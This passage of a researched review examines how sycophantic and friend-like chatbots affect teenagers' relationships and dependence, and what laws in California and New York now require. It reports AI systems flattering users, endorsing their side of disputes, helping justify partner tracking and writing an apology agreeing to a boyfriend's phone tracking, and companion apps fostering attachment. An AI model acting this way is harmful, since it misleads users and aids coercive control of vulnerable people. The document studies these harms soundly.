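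There are other reasons to treat the result cautiously. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the study's four main outcomes. Of those four, only participants' preference between advice from AI and advice from people clearly changed. They did not feel significantly less understood by other people, become less humble about their opinions or rate themselves more highly compared with the average person. If three weeks of flattery had seriously distorted how they saw their relationships, it would probably have affected how well they felt others understood them.

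In the last study, 500 people talked briefly with each of the three kinds of chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Ordinary chatbots might have weaker effects than these, because the sycophantic version was meant to agree every time, whereas Anthropic found flattery in a quarter of Claude's relationship conversations, and newer models may flatter less than GPT-4o. Their effects could also be stronger, because commercial chatbots increasingly keep information about users between conversations, unlike the chatbots in the three-week study. That memory could make people feel better understood and, if Bhattacharjee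 and colleagues are right, make the chatbots more agreeable.

### Less willing to apologize, but no quicker to blame

In an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that complaining to a sycophantic chatbot lowers people's opinion of whoever they complained about. They ran the study because such an effect could have been a simple explanation for their result. After one conversation about a conflict, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

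This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that one conversation made people surer they were right. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both papers, so this is not a dispute between rival groups. The sample was also not obviously too small. If the researchers split it about evenly between the two chatbots, they could have reliably detected an effect somewhat smaller than the one on willingness to repair in the live chats.

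The most likely reason for the difference is that the two teams compared flattery with different things. Cheng and colleagues compared it with disapproval. Suppose people who have quarreled with a friend would normally rate their willingness to apologize at 4 out of 7. If criticism raises the rating to 4.5 and flattery leaves it at 4, the flattered group will look less willing even though flattery had no effect. Without a neutral group, there is no way to tell whether criticism raised the rating or flattery lowered it. Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral group, and found no difference between it and the flattered group.

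But Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because people often took them as quiet approval. A boy who writes that he ignored his girlfriend all weekend because she deserved it, and gets back a balanced list of considerations, may think the reply means he did nothing wrong. If people took the neutral chatbot's replies this way in the additional study, both groups received some affirmation, and comparing them would understate the effect of flattery.

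The teams also asked about different things. Blame and perspective-taking concern the other person, while Cheng and colleagues asked mostly about participants' own conduct. Someone can understand why a friend is hurt, blame her no more than before, and still feel no need to apologize. Flattery might affect people's view of themselves more than their view of others.

A difference in models is a less convincing explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Cheng and colleagues built their imagined disputes from cases in which GPT-4o had sided with the writer. For the live chats, Cheng's team checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial ones. The instructions given to the chatbots differed, though, and one chatbot may have flattered people more convincingly than the other.

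The effect on a teenager depends on whom he would have asked instead. A boy who asks an agreeable chatbot rather than an honest friend misses the push to apologize that the friend would have given him. For a boy who would otherwise have asked nobody, the additional study suggests that one flattering conversation may not make him think worse of the other person.

### Controlling partners

At the Center for the Developing Adolescent panel, Ha pointed out that language models learn from human writing and that people are "not that great" at healthy relationships. A model could therefore reproduce the patterns that lead to dating violence. The coercive cycle in her example would develop only if the chatbot endorsed a teenager's attempts to control a partner, the endorsement made the teenager more controlling, and the added pressure led to violence.

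There is some evidence that chatbots will endorse controlling behavior. In December 2025, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, gave each of six chatbots 1,600 requests asking it to justify digital abuse, such as tracking or threatening someone. Four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97%.

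Even the two stricter chatbots were more lenient when the victim was a partner. The researchers sent them pairs of requests that differed only in the victim, for example a wife in one and a stranger in the other. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when the victim was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times. About two-thirds of Claude's failures in the main test involved monitoring someone with technology, which is probably the kind of control a jealous teenager is most likely to try.

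However, these were explicit requests for a justification. The teenager in Ha's example only describes his situation, and a chatbot that writes excuses on demand might still tell him that checking his girlfriend's phone is a bad idea. The researchers also used the models through the developer interface, so the results may not apply to a teenager's account with extra protections.

In *Same violence, different answer* (2026), the same team looked at the other partner. In June and July 2026, they wrote to seven models as a woman whose boyfriend wanted to track her phone. She blamed herself for refusing and asked for help writing a letter to apologize and agree to the tracking. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter, but the other five models wrote it in 30% of their English replies and 80% of their Chinese ones. Many replies described the boyfriend's behavior as controlling but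 still included the letter.

This could matter for the coercive cycle, because if a chatbot helps a girl give in gracefully, her boyfriend learns that pressure works, even if he never uses a chatbot himself. But the five models declined to write the letter more often when the request added that he was too upset to eat or sleep.

Neither audit included any users. It is not known whether a chatbot's endorsement makes people more controlling. The closest evidence is the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which involved adults and everyday disputes. The link from coercion to violence is also uncertain among teenagers, since the studies of filmed couples found little or no sign of it.

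No study appears to have tested Ha's whole argument. The worry is reasonable because some chatbots will help a controlling partner who asks, but there is no evidence yet that chatbots have made teenage relationships more violent.

### From adults to teenagers

The effects might be larger in teenagers because they have less experience to compare with what a chatbot tells them. A 38-year-old has had decades to learn that good friends are sometimes tired, distracted or unconvinced. A 14-year-old who is only starting to date has little idea how a boyfriend normally reacts to a complaint, so a chatbot's reaction could shape their expectations more. Adolescents also tend to like chatbots that sound like a friend. A warm tone did not make flattery more persuasive in the experiments with adults, so this preference may matter mainly because it brings teenagers back more often.

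The effects might be smaller because most teenagers get far less of this advice. Participants in the three-week study had 12 conversations about personal problems. The keyboard data suggest that young people who ask for help with a real interaction do so on only a few days a year. Teenagers also spend most weekdays among classmates who are quick to tell them when they are being unreasonable, which may keep their expectations realistic.

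Teenagers may not want constant agreement, either. In the experiment on dating advice, they preferred answers that accepted their feelings but questioned their interpretation of events. Most adults in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the sycophantic chatbot, but the alternatives were a neutral chatbot and one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning. Neither was quite like the answers teenagers rated highest. Some of those adults might have chosen a kind but honest chatbot if they had been offered one.

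Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery's effects on adults were no stronger among those with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to people who seem vulnerable. But Ha herself told the panel that adulthood is "a very different developmental time" from adolescence, so even the adult experiments that support her warning may not apply to teenagers.

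Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning teenagers to an agreeable or an impartial chatbot for several weeks, then asking what they expect from friends and partners. Parents and ethics committees might object to giving teenagers a chatbot built to flatter them. Researchers could avoid that objection by recruiting teenagers who already ask a chatbot for advice and giving half of them a less agreeable version. They could also ask friends whether the teenagers had become easier or harder to get along with.

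## Which teenagers benefit, and which come to depend on chatbots?

Young people who feel they can't take their problems to anyone they know seem most likely to depend on chatbots. They may also have the most to gain, since nobody else is helping them. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and Reddit posts, so it shows who depends on chatbots better than it shows why.

We can learn little from average effects about which teenagers benefit from chatbots and which come to depend on them. Among adults who gave up AI assistants, loneliness fell by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. That could mean that everyone became very slightly less lonely, or that one person in ten improved by a full standard deviation and the other nine didn't change at all. A parent would want to know which of these happened, and whether their own child is likely to be among those who improve.

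### Having friends and having someone to tell

The Rithm Project surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24, so some respondents were adults. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* reports that the researchers sorted all the respondents into four groups. About 28% rarely or never used AI, and 39% used it mainly for tasks such as homework. Another 18% used it for personal support, and 15% talked to AI characters.

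The researchers divided the 18% into "social processors" and "private processors". Both groups said they had plenty of friends, and both used AI to work through their feelings. But Freeland Fisher reports in *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* that most social processors always had someone to turn to, compared with 7% of private processors. Private processors were also more than twice as likely to feel an urge to use AI more and more.

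Suppose two 16-year-old girls each ask ChatGPT about a fight with a best friend. One also calls her cousin. The other eats lunch with six people every day but thinks they are sick of hearing about her problems. A survey that measured only how often the girls used AI would not distinguish between them.

Kashyap Rajesh, a Cornell student who consulted on the report, told The 74 that the predictors of dependent use were people feeling like a burden, feeling unable to be their real selves, or feeling they had no one to turn to. He said the number of friends they had, and even how lonely they felt, barely predicted it. One 24-year-old man had gone back to AI because he noticed people were tired of hearing the same complaint.

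Julia Freeland Fisher, who advised on the study, thinks people should burden one another because doing so builds reciprocity. A girl who takes every quarrel to a chatbot to spare her friends gives them less reason to bring their quarrels to her. She loses the habit of mutual help, even if she never avoids a difficult conversation.

Rajesh gave no figures for how strongly these feelings predicted dependence, and part of the finding may be circular. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes private processors as likely to choose AI over people when they have a problem. If the researchers used that preference to form the group, it is unsurprising that few of its members had someone to turn to. The data are also correlational. A boy might rely on a chatbot because he feels like a burden, or he might start to feel like a burden after getting used to a chatbot that can't get tired of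 listening.

The weak link between loneliness and dependence also needs explaining, since the Gallup survey found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. One possible reason is that the people who rarely or never used AI were the most isolated of the four groups, according to Spark & Stitch Institute. Lonely teenagers who never use a chatbot can't become dependent on it, so if the researchers included them in the comparison, the link would look weaker even if loneliness matters a good deal among users.

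Many of these non-users were poor. Young people from low-income households were more likely than those from high-income ones to feel like a burden (57% against 42%) and much less likely to feel a strong sense of belonging at school (34% against 62%). They were also much less likely to use AI. So some young people who might benefit from a free source of advice aren't using it.

In a survey of school students, 57.7% of those who sought emotional support from AI met the researchers' criteria for serious emotional problems, about twice the 29.2% rate among other students, according to the University of Ottawa's website. Once the researchers accounted for loneliness, how much students felt they mattered to others and several other factors, the rate among those who sought support from AI was only 26% higher. Much of the gap therefore seems to reflect differences in the students' lives that go along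 with seeking support from AI.

### A chatbot that sounds like a friend

A chatbot's manner also appeals to some teenagers more than others. For *I am here for you*, the experiment with 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15, the researchers had GPT-4.5 write two conversations of almost equal length. In both, classmates have ignored a student's ideas for a group project. The friend-like chatbot tells the student that it cares and adds, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The plain one says that AI has no feelings and explains that groups sometimes overlook good ideas by accident. Both chatbots encourage the student to speak to the group, and by the end the student plans to do so the next day.

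Everyone read both conversations, in random order. Twenty-seven young people wanted neither chatbot, almost as many as preferred the plain one. Of the rest, 67% preferred the friend-like chatbot, 14% preferred the plain one, and 19% liked both equally. Parents, choosing for their child, were more cautious, with 53% preferring the friend-like chatbot and 29% the plain one.

The young people also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

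| Quality | Friend-like chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The difference in helpfulness between the two styles was not statistically significant, so the researchers conclude that the two seemed similarly helpful. But that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant, so a plain style may well make a chatbot seem less helpful. Boys rated the friend-like chatbot slightly higher than girls did on all five qualities.

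Parents rated their child's relationships on scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Young people who preferred the friend-like chatbot averaged 46.6 for family relationships, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the plain one. They also got on less well with peers than those who liked both chatbots equally, but not clearly less well than those who preferred the plain one. They themselves reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). The result for stress weakened when the researchers accounted for how much the young people used AI and whether they had a mental health diagnosis. Depression, which parents rated, did not differ significantly.

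Two-thirds of the teenagers who made a choice preferred the friend-like chatbot, and their average anxiety was close to normal. The few who preferred the plain chatbot had unusually low anxiety.

The findings also don't establish that a friend-like style causes difficulties, because the researchers could not control what family relationships the teenagers had. A boy who gets on badly with his father may like a chatbot that promises to stand by him because he doesn't hear that at home. Or he may have spent months on a companion app, come to like that style, and drifted away from his family. An anxious temperament could also explain both the bad relationship and the preference.

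The researchers partly checked the second possibility. The link with family relationships remained when they accounted for whether a young person had ever used a companion app, as 58% had. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish someone who tried Replika once from someone who uses it every night. The experiment measured how much participants liked a chatbot's replies to an imaginary student, not whether they depended on chatbots themselves.

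### Advice for LGBTQ+ people

The Arizona State researchers listed LGBTQIA+ teenagers among those whom AI might help most. Yet LGBTQ+ people seem to ask chatbots for relationship advice less than others do. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 adults, most of them 25 or older, whether they had used a chatbot in 15 situations involving relationships, mental health, or gender and sexual health. In the relationship situations, the 60 LGBTQ+ participants were about 10 percentage points less likely to have used one than the 13 others. Because the comparison group was so small, the true difference could be anything from almost zero to about 22 points.

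Participants' decisions about using chatbots depended partly on whether they had supportive people around them or could afford professional help. Some thought a chatbot might be less biased against LGBTQ+ people than the people they knew offline. Others avoided chatbots because of concerns about privacy or sycophancy.

The Rithm Project found a similar reluctance among younger people. Groos reports in *It's there when people aren't* that 34% of LGBTQ+ respondents in the project's survey avoided AI because of their values, compared with 13.5% of others. LGBTQ+ respondents were also more likely to feel like a burden and to feel that they had no one to turn to. They had lower rates of dependence on AI and of replacing people with it, although they were more likely to hide their use. Rajesh's account would lead one to expect more dependence, not less. The lower rates are probably partly because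 many of them didn't use AI at all, so feeling like a burden doesn't make someone dependent on a chatbot unless they are willing to use one.

The benefits are easier to see in individual cases. Will Liem, who studies how LGBTQ+ teenagers use technology, told Groos about a girl who sensed some tension in her first relationship with another girl. She asked her friends how she could be a better partner, and they all told her she was doing everything right. She went to ChatGPT for the criticism her friends hadn't given her.

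Another of Liem's participants used ChatGPT to think about where they might fit on the asexual and aromantic spectrum. They liked the questions it raised, and then discussed the possibilities with their partner. A Muslim boy who was working out what it meant to be bisexual got much the same answers from ChatGPT as from hostile strangers on Reddit, but ChatGPT's gentler tone made them easier to accept. That tone could also make a bad answer easier to accept.

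Liem said that the teenagers he worked with all wished for a person they could trust, and none wished for an app. Hopelab likewise reports that young people turn to AI partly because human support isn't reliably available, although some said AI gave them better or more concrete advice.

### What parents don't see

Parents and teenagers describe AI companions rather differently on Reddit. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts from two forums for teenagers with 139 posts from six forums for parents. Teenagers mentioned a benefit in 40% of their posts and parents in 30%. Emotional support appeared in 27% of teenagers' posts and 5% of parents', while sexual or otherwise unsuitable content appeared in 6% of teenagers' posts and 47% of parents'.

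The researchers think parents write about what they can see. A parent may notice a light on at 2 a.m. or explicit messages in a chat log, but a conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other. This fits the finding that parents mentioned dependence almost as often as teenagers did (16% versus 19%).

However, parents tend to post on these forums when something has gone wrong, and many were writing about young children. The 5% of posts that mentioned emotional support amounted to only seven. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how little value parents see in chatbots, though it is good evidence that many teenagers value them.

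Teenagers mostly valued comfort. Only 4% of their posts mentioned useful advice, and only eight posts mentioned practicing social skills. Some of the advice was important. One teenager came to see a relationship from another angle, and another realized that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault. But a boy who feels better after complaining to a chatbot about his best friend hasn't necessarily learned anything about the friend.

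About 9% of posts from both teenagers and parents expressed worry that AI was taking the place of people. Teenagers described spending less time with friends, parents and partners, or being less open with them. Parents mostly worried that their children would stop talking to them.

### How dependence begins and ends

Accounts differ on how young people come to rely on AI. Alison Lee told The 74 that they typically turned to it after a particular crisis, such as a fight with a best friend, when they didn't want other friends to take sides. Rajesh described a gradual drift, in which AI helps with an essay, then a text message, and eventually a breakup. The Rithm Project's *What Don't We Know?* calls the survey a snapshot, and data from a single point in time can't show which path is more common.

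In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Drexel University researchers Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analyzed 318 posts from a forum about Character.AI, by users who appeared from their posts to be 13 to 17. In about 12% of the posts, teenagers said they used the chatbot to cope with stress or distress, and in 8% because they were lonely. Fewer posts gave creative projects (3%) or boredom (2.5%) as a reason.

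Some teenagers then began using the app more. One had used it only now and then before becoming depressed, but afterward used it every day. Another counted 89 hours of screen time in a week. About 14% of posts described an attachment to a character, and 8% described damaged relationships or deeper isolation. One teenager had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to the app.

Teenagers most often wanted to stop because they realized the app was harming them (13%). Others used it less once they had made friends, started a relationship or found other things to do (6%). One no longer saw any point in role-playing with a bot after getting a boyfriend. Others cut back because new filters had made the conversations dull (5%). A teenager's heavy use may therefore sometimes end when their social life improves, but about 5% of posts described quitting and then going back, often when the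 teenager felt low.

In the posts, the researchers found examples of all six features that psychologists use to describe behavioral addiction: preoccupation, using the activity to change one's mood, needing more of it, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. That doesn't establish that these teenagers had an addiction, because the researchers set out to look for those features and defined some broadly. For instance, they counted being upset about a software update as a sign of withdrawal. They acknowledge that other scholars object to calling heavy use an addiction unless it causes distress or impairment. Some posts do describe impairment, including one from a teenager who had skipped classes to use the app.

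Young people's reports that they need AI require the same care. In *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, Zimmermann reports that many 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI daily say it would be hard to go without it. A student could say that because they use AI for every chemistry assignment, without being attached to it.

The posts also can't show how many users become dependent. The researchers found them by searching for words such as "obsessed", "unhealthy" and forms of "addict", so they mostly found teenagers who were already worried about their use. Someone who chatted with a character for a month and got bored would have had little reason to post. The posts date from before November 2025, when Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18.

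In a larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analyzed 3,930 posts from many forums, again searching for signs of attachment and overuse. They used a language model to identify writers who were probably teenagers, so some may have been adults. One user wrote that a chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. This is very close to what the Arizona State researchers mean by maladaptive relational learning, though it is one person's explanation of their own feelings.

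Other users wrote about how chatbots had affected their love lives. One practiced romantic conversations with a chatbot until they felt confident enough to tell their crush they liked him. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. Some companion apps act needy, which may make such guilt more likely.

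## What could companies, schools, parents and lawmakers do?

Companies could make chatbots flatter teenagers less and act less like friends, and new laws in California and New York will soon require both. Experiments, mostly with adults, give these changes some support. Even with these changes, schools, counselors and parents would still have to help lonely teenagers find other people to talk to. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these measures improves teenagers' relationships.

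### The laws so far

California's first law on the subject, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that responds in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do rather than how the company advertises it, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. A company that knows a user is a minor must tell them that they are talking to AI. It must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours during continuous use, though few teenagers who ask for advice about a friend will talk long enough to see the reminder.

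In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. Even OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering minors excessively, simulating romantic interest in them or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Companies must also set defaults for minors that turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and that limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

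These duties begin on July 1, 2027. The law also deletes the older duties toward minors but gives no date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1, so the three-hour reminders appear to lapse six months before the new duties start.

New York's law starts sooner, on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, apart from tools restricted to a narrow purpose such as customer service. It therefore applies to ordinary advice from a general chatbot. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000.

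Congress has not passed anything comparable. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and, according to K-12 Dive, require all chatbot users to verify their age. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), but the full Senate had still not voted on it by late June. The House passed its own package of online child safety bills that month. In August a Senate committee advanced four rival proposals, some of them about chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

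| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Chatbots it covers | Main rules for under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Those that can meet social needs | Disclosure that it is AI, breaks every three hours |
| California SB 1119 | Signed, main duties from July 2027 | The same | Limits on flattery, romance, memory and time |
| New York S. 9051-B | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Nearly all conversational AI | Bans on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature |
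| Federal GUARD Act | Passed a Senate committee, not law | Companions, with age checks for all chatbots | No access to companions |

The line between a companion and a general chatbot matters most for the GUARD Act. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that opposes the bill, describes the companions it would ban as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support (*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, 2026). ChatGPT does all three when a girl tells it about a breakup, though OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT for that. Companies have an interest in where lawmakers draw the line, and McQue reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules.

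### Too much agreement

Companies can reduce flattery through training, as Anthropic did when it roughly halved the rate in its own tests of relationship conversations. Deciding what a chatbot should do instead is harder. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes a two-day workshop where staff from AI companies, child safety groups and universities drafted replies to imaginary teenagers. They agreed that a chatbot should not routinely agree with users under 18 and should be cautious when it knows little about the situation. If a boy writes that his girlfriend is ignoring him, a cautious chatbot might ask what led up to it, or how she would describe it, before judging her.

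This was a consensus among experts, and Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that it does not prove any long-term effect. Thao Ha contributed to the report, so it is also not an independent check on the Arizona State warning.

Neugnot-Cerioli cites a field experiment on schoolwork that suggests another approach. High school students practiced mathematics with a tutor built on GPT-4. Those who used an ordinary chat interface did worse once they lost access, but a version that gave hints reduced this harm. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot can recognize when a student seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment and guide them through the steps instead.

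A chatbot could treat a quarrel the same way, by asking a girl what she wants her friend to understand before suggesting any wording. But relationship skills may not be learned the way algebra is, and a teenager who is upset may have less patience for questions than one studying for a test.

A company that does any of this on its own risks losing users, who tend to prefer an agreeable chatbot and can switch to a competitor's. A law that applies to every company reduces that risk. The risk may also be smaller with teenagers, who rated kind but honest dating advice highest.

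A legal ban on flattery is hard to write. California's law forbids praise that is "disproportionate to the context", while New York's forbids "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either term. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

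A chatbot should sometimes take the user's side. If a girl objects to her boyfriend reading her messages, it should tell her that she is entitled to object. A company worried about fines might prefer its chatbot to give her a balanced list of considerations, which would be worse advice. Regulators could reduce this risk by looking for patterns across replies instead of judging each reply alone. For example, they could describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side, and see whether it sides with the writer both times.

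Both states also restrict chatbots' memory. This may reduce flattery too, since models agreed with users more often when they had a profile of them, but it also makes the advice less personal. New York will not allow a chatbot to use personal matters that a minor told it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, so a girl who explained a fight with her sister on Monday will have to explain it again on Wednesday.

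### A friend-like manner

A chatbot can give sound advice and still encourage a teenager to depend on it. At the workshop that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, participants wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend got jealous when she talked to other friends. Both suggested the same calm words for the friend. The plainer reply ended by suggesting she talk to a trusted adult if she felt stuck. The warmer one was written as if the chatbot had gone through the same thing at her age, and it ended, "Tell me what she said next and we'll plan what you send."

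Participants consistently thought the warmer reply was riskier, even though both replies gave the same advice. They had written the replies to show this contrast, so their agreement isn't surprising. A four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, which Neugnot-Cerioli also cites, is stronger evidence. Adults whose chatbot behaved more like someone in a relationship with them showed growing signs of attachment and came to see it as a companion instead of a tool.

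*Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in May 2026, argued that a chatbot for minors should build rapport only for a specific purpose, such as effective tutoring, and never to create attachment for its own sake. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its rules for users under 18 bar ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. Common Sense Media's tests after the launch showed that the rules don't always work.

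Reminders that the chatbot is not a person are the easiest measure to require and probably among the weakest. Neugnot-Cerioli notes that many teenagers can know they are talking to a machine and still feel that it is a person. Among adults, neither warning labels nor a machine-like tone made flattery less persuasive.

If chatbots became less friendly, young people who get on badly with their families might miss the friendly tone most, since they were more likely to prefer it. Some may find it easier to admit a problem to a chatbot that sounds kind. The workshop participants could not agree on how much empathy to allow, because warmth can lead a teenager to seek help but can also make them dependent on the chatbot.

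New York's law allows less than many of those experts might. It bans replies that present the chatbot's "personal opinions", and questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the minor wrote. It also bans replies suggesting that the chatbot is a human character, even a fictional one, which should end most romantic role-play.

Read literally, however, the law would also stop a chatbot from playing a boy's girlfriend so that he can rehearse an apology. AskElle might have to change as well, since it speaks through an avatar of its founder and asks shy boys why they are scared. The state attorney general can issue regulations under the law and could use them to allow rehearsal.

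### Less time with the chatbot, more with people

California's time limits are the most direct response to displacement. They will interrupt a teenager who spends every evening with an AI character but hardly affect one who asks a single question about a friend. The evidence for them is indirect. Adults who gave up AI assistants saw slightly more people, but heavier users did not benefit more than lighter ones. A teenager who reaches the two-hour limit may switch to another company's app or scroll through videos instead.

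Only a parent with a linked account can change California's defaults. If no parent links an account, the limits stay in place until the user turns 18. This protects teenagers whose parents pay little attention, but it is harder on a 17-year-old who doesn't want to link her account to her parents' because she hasn't told them she is gay. Parents can also block access for children under 16, which could remove the only source of advice for a 15-year-old who is having trouble with a parent.

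Chatbots could also reduce displacement by sending users back to people. In a report on workshops at Stanford with clinicians, young people and technology companies, Hopelab recommends that AI systems prompt teenagers to contact trusted adults and spend time with friends in person. It also recommends that the systems offer several options instead of one strong recommendation, so that teenagers make their own decisions.

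The experiment in which adults used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation supports this approach, but those adults had a particular person and subject in mind. Teenagers would probably start to skip a general suggestion to "talk to someone you trust" if it came at the end of every answer. It could also hurt a teenager who has just said they have no one they trust. A chatbot could first ask the teenager whether they would feel comfortable telling anyone, and help them think of someone if they can't.

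California's law does not require such prompts in everyday conversations. It does forbid chatbots from discouraging minors from taking breaks or from telling an appropriate adult about health and safety concerns. Companies must also assess the risk of severe psychological harm, and minors can sue over emotional harm only if it amounts to serious distress. A boy who gradually gets worse at settling arguments would probably not meet either standard, so the law may do little about the slow loss of skills that the Arizona State researchers describe.

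### The dispute over age limits

Supporters of a ban think AI companions are too risky for minors no matter how companies adjust them. They point to unsafe replies and to teenagers who come to depend on them. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, James Steyer of Common Sense Media said the research is clear that nobody under 18 should use unsafe AI companions. Representative Blake Moore, who is leading the GUARD Act in the House, said the bill would steer minors toward more in-person interactions, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

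That is possible, but the evidence is thin even among adults, and a ban would remove the benefits along with the risks. ITIF argues that companions can help minors by acting as tutors, coaches or therapists. Hopelab reports that Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064, over concerns that it could block useful tools. Adam's Law then built on some of that bill's provisions while letting minors keep access.

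Any rule that applies only to minors requires companies to find out which users are minors. The teenagers who advised the Arizona State University researchers called age verification ineffective and said it did not reflect their needs. Speaking about AI, one of them told the university that "there is almost no way not to use it anymore".

Companies now try to determine users' ages in several ways. Anthropic limits Claude to adults, but Common Sense Media's reviewers got in by giving false ages. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company began estimating in January 2026 whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, so a teenager who claims to be 25 may still get the version for teenagers. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges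 its system can make mistakes.

California and New York handle uncertainty about age differently from a ban. In California, companies can use an age signal from the user's phone or app store, or skip the check and apply most of the protections to everyone. In New York, companies must treat a user as a minor until they establish otherwise, and the user's word is not enough. They must offer at least one method of checking age that does not involve government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and they must delete the data afterward.

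This makes mistakes less harmful. A 15-year-old who gets around a ban ends up using an adult chatbot with no protection. In New York, a 15-year-old whose age the company can't establish gets the restricted version. But adults who refuse an age check also lose features. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, objected to this in an earlier version of the bill and warned that students from poorer families would suffer most if companies withdrew educational tools.

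The technology trade association CCIA (2026) argued that vague definitions would discourage companies from offering beneficial AI to young people, and that New York should protect only children under 13. Its members would bear the cost of the law, but Gluck gave a similar warning about vague wording. The proposed age limit is less convincing, because it would exclude nearly all the teenagers who are starting to date.

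Some opponents would leave more to parents. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also published by ITIF, recommends better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that another federal bill's rules about parental control are too rigid.

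Researchers could help settle part of the dispute by studying what Character.AI's teenage users did after November 2025. The case for a ban would be much stronger if the teenagers saw more of their friends, and weaker if they moved to apps with fewer safeguards.

### Someone else to talk to

None of these rules gives a teenager a person to confide in, and making a chatbot less engaging doesn't help someone who has nobody to turn to. Professional help is also scarce. Hopelab reports that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 40% of them received no mental health care.

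The Arizona State researchers recommend more counselors and relationship education. More counselors would help teenagers with serious problems, but most teenagers would not book an appointment about a friend who has stopped replying. Relationship education could reach everyone, and schools could build on existing programs such as Safe Dates, but the university's announcement cites no trial of such education.

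Schools could also take the simpler, inexpensive step of pairing new students with each other. A randomly chosen fellow student eased university students' loneliness more than a chatbot did. But the idea needs testing with younger teenagers, who may be less kind to a partner they didn't choose. Radesky and colleagues similarly advise clinicians to help teenagers who seek AI companionship find offline activities that match their interests.

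They also suggest asking teenagers, without judgment, which AI products they have tried and when they think it is all right to use AI for questions about life. Parents could ask the same questions. Radesky and colleagues recommend phone settings that stop children from installing social AI apps. These settings would make companion apps harder to get, but as they point out, teenagers can also reach these products through a web browser.

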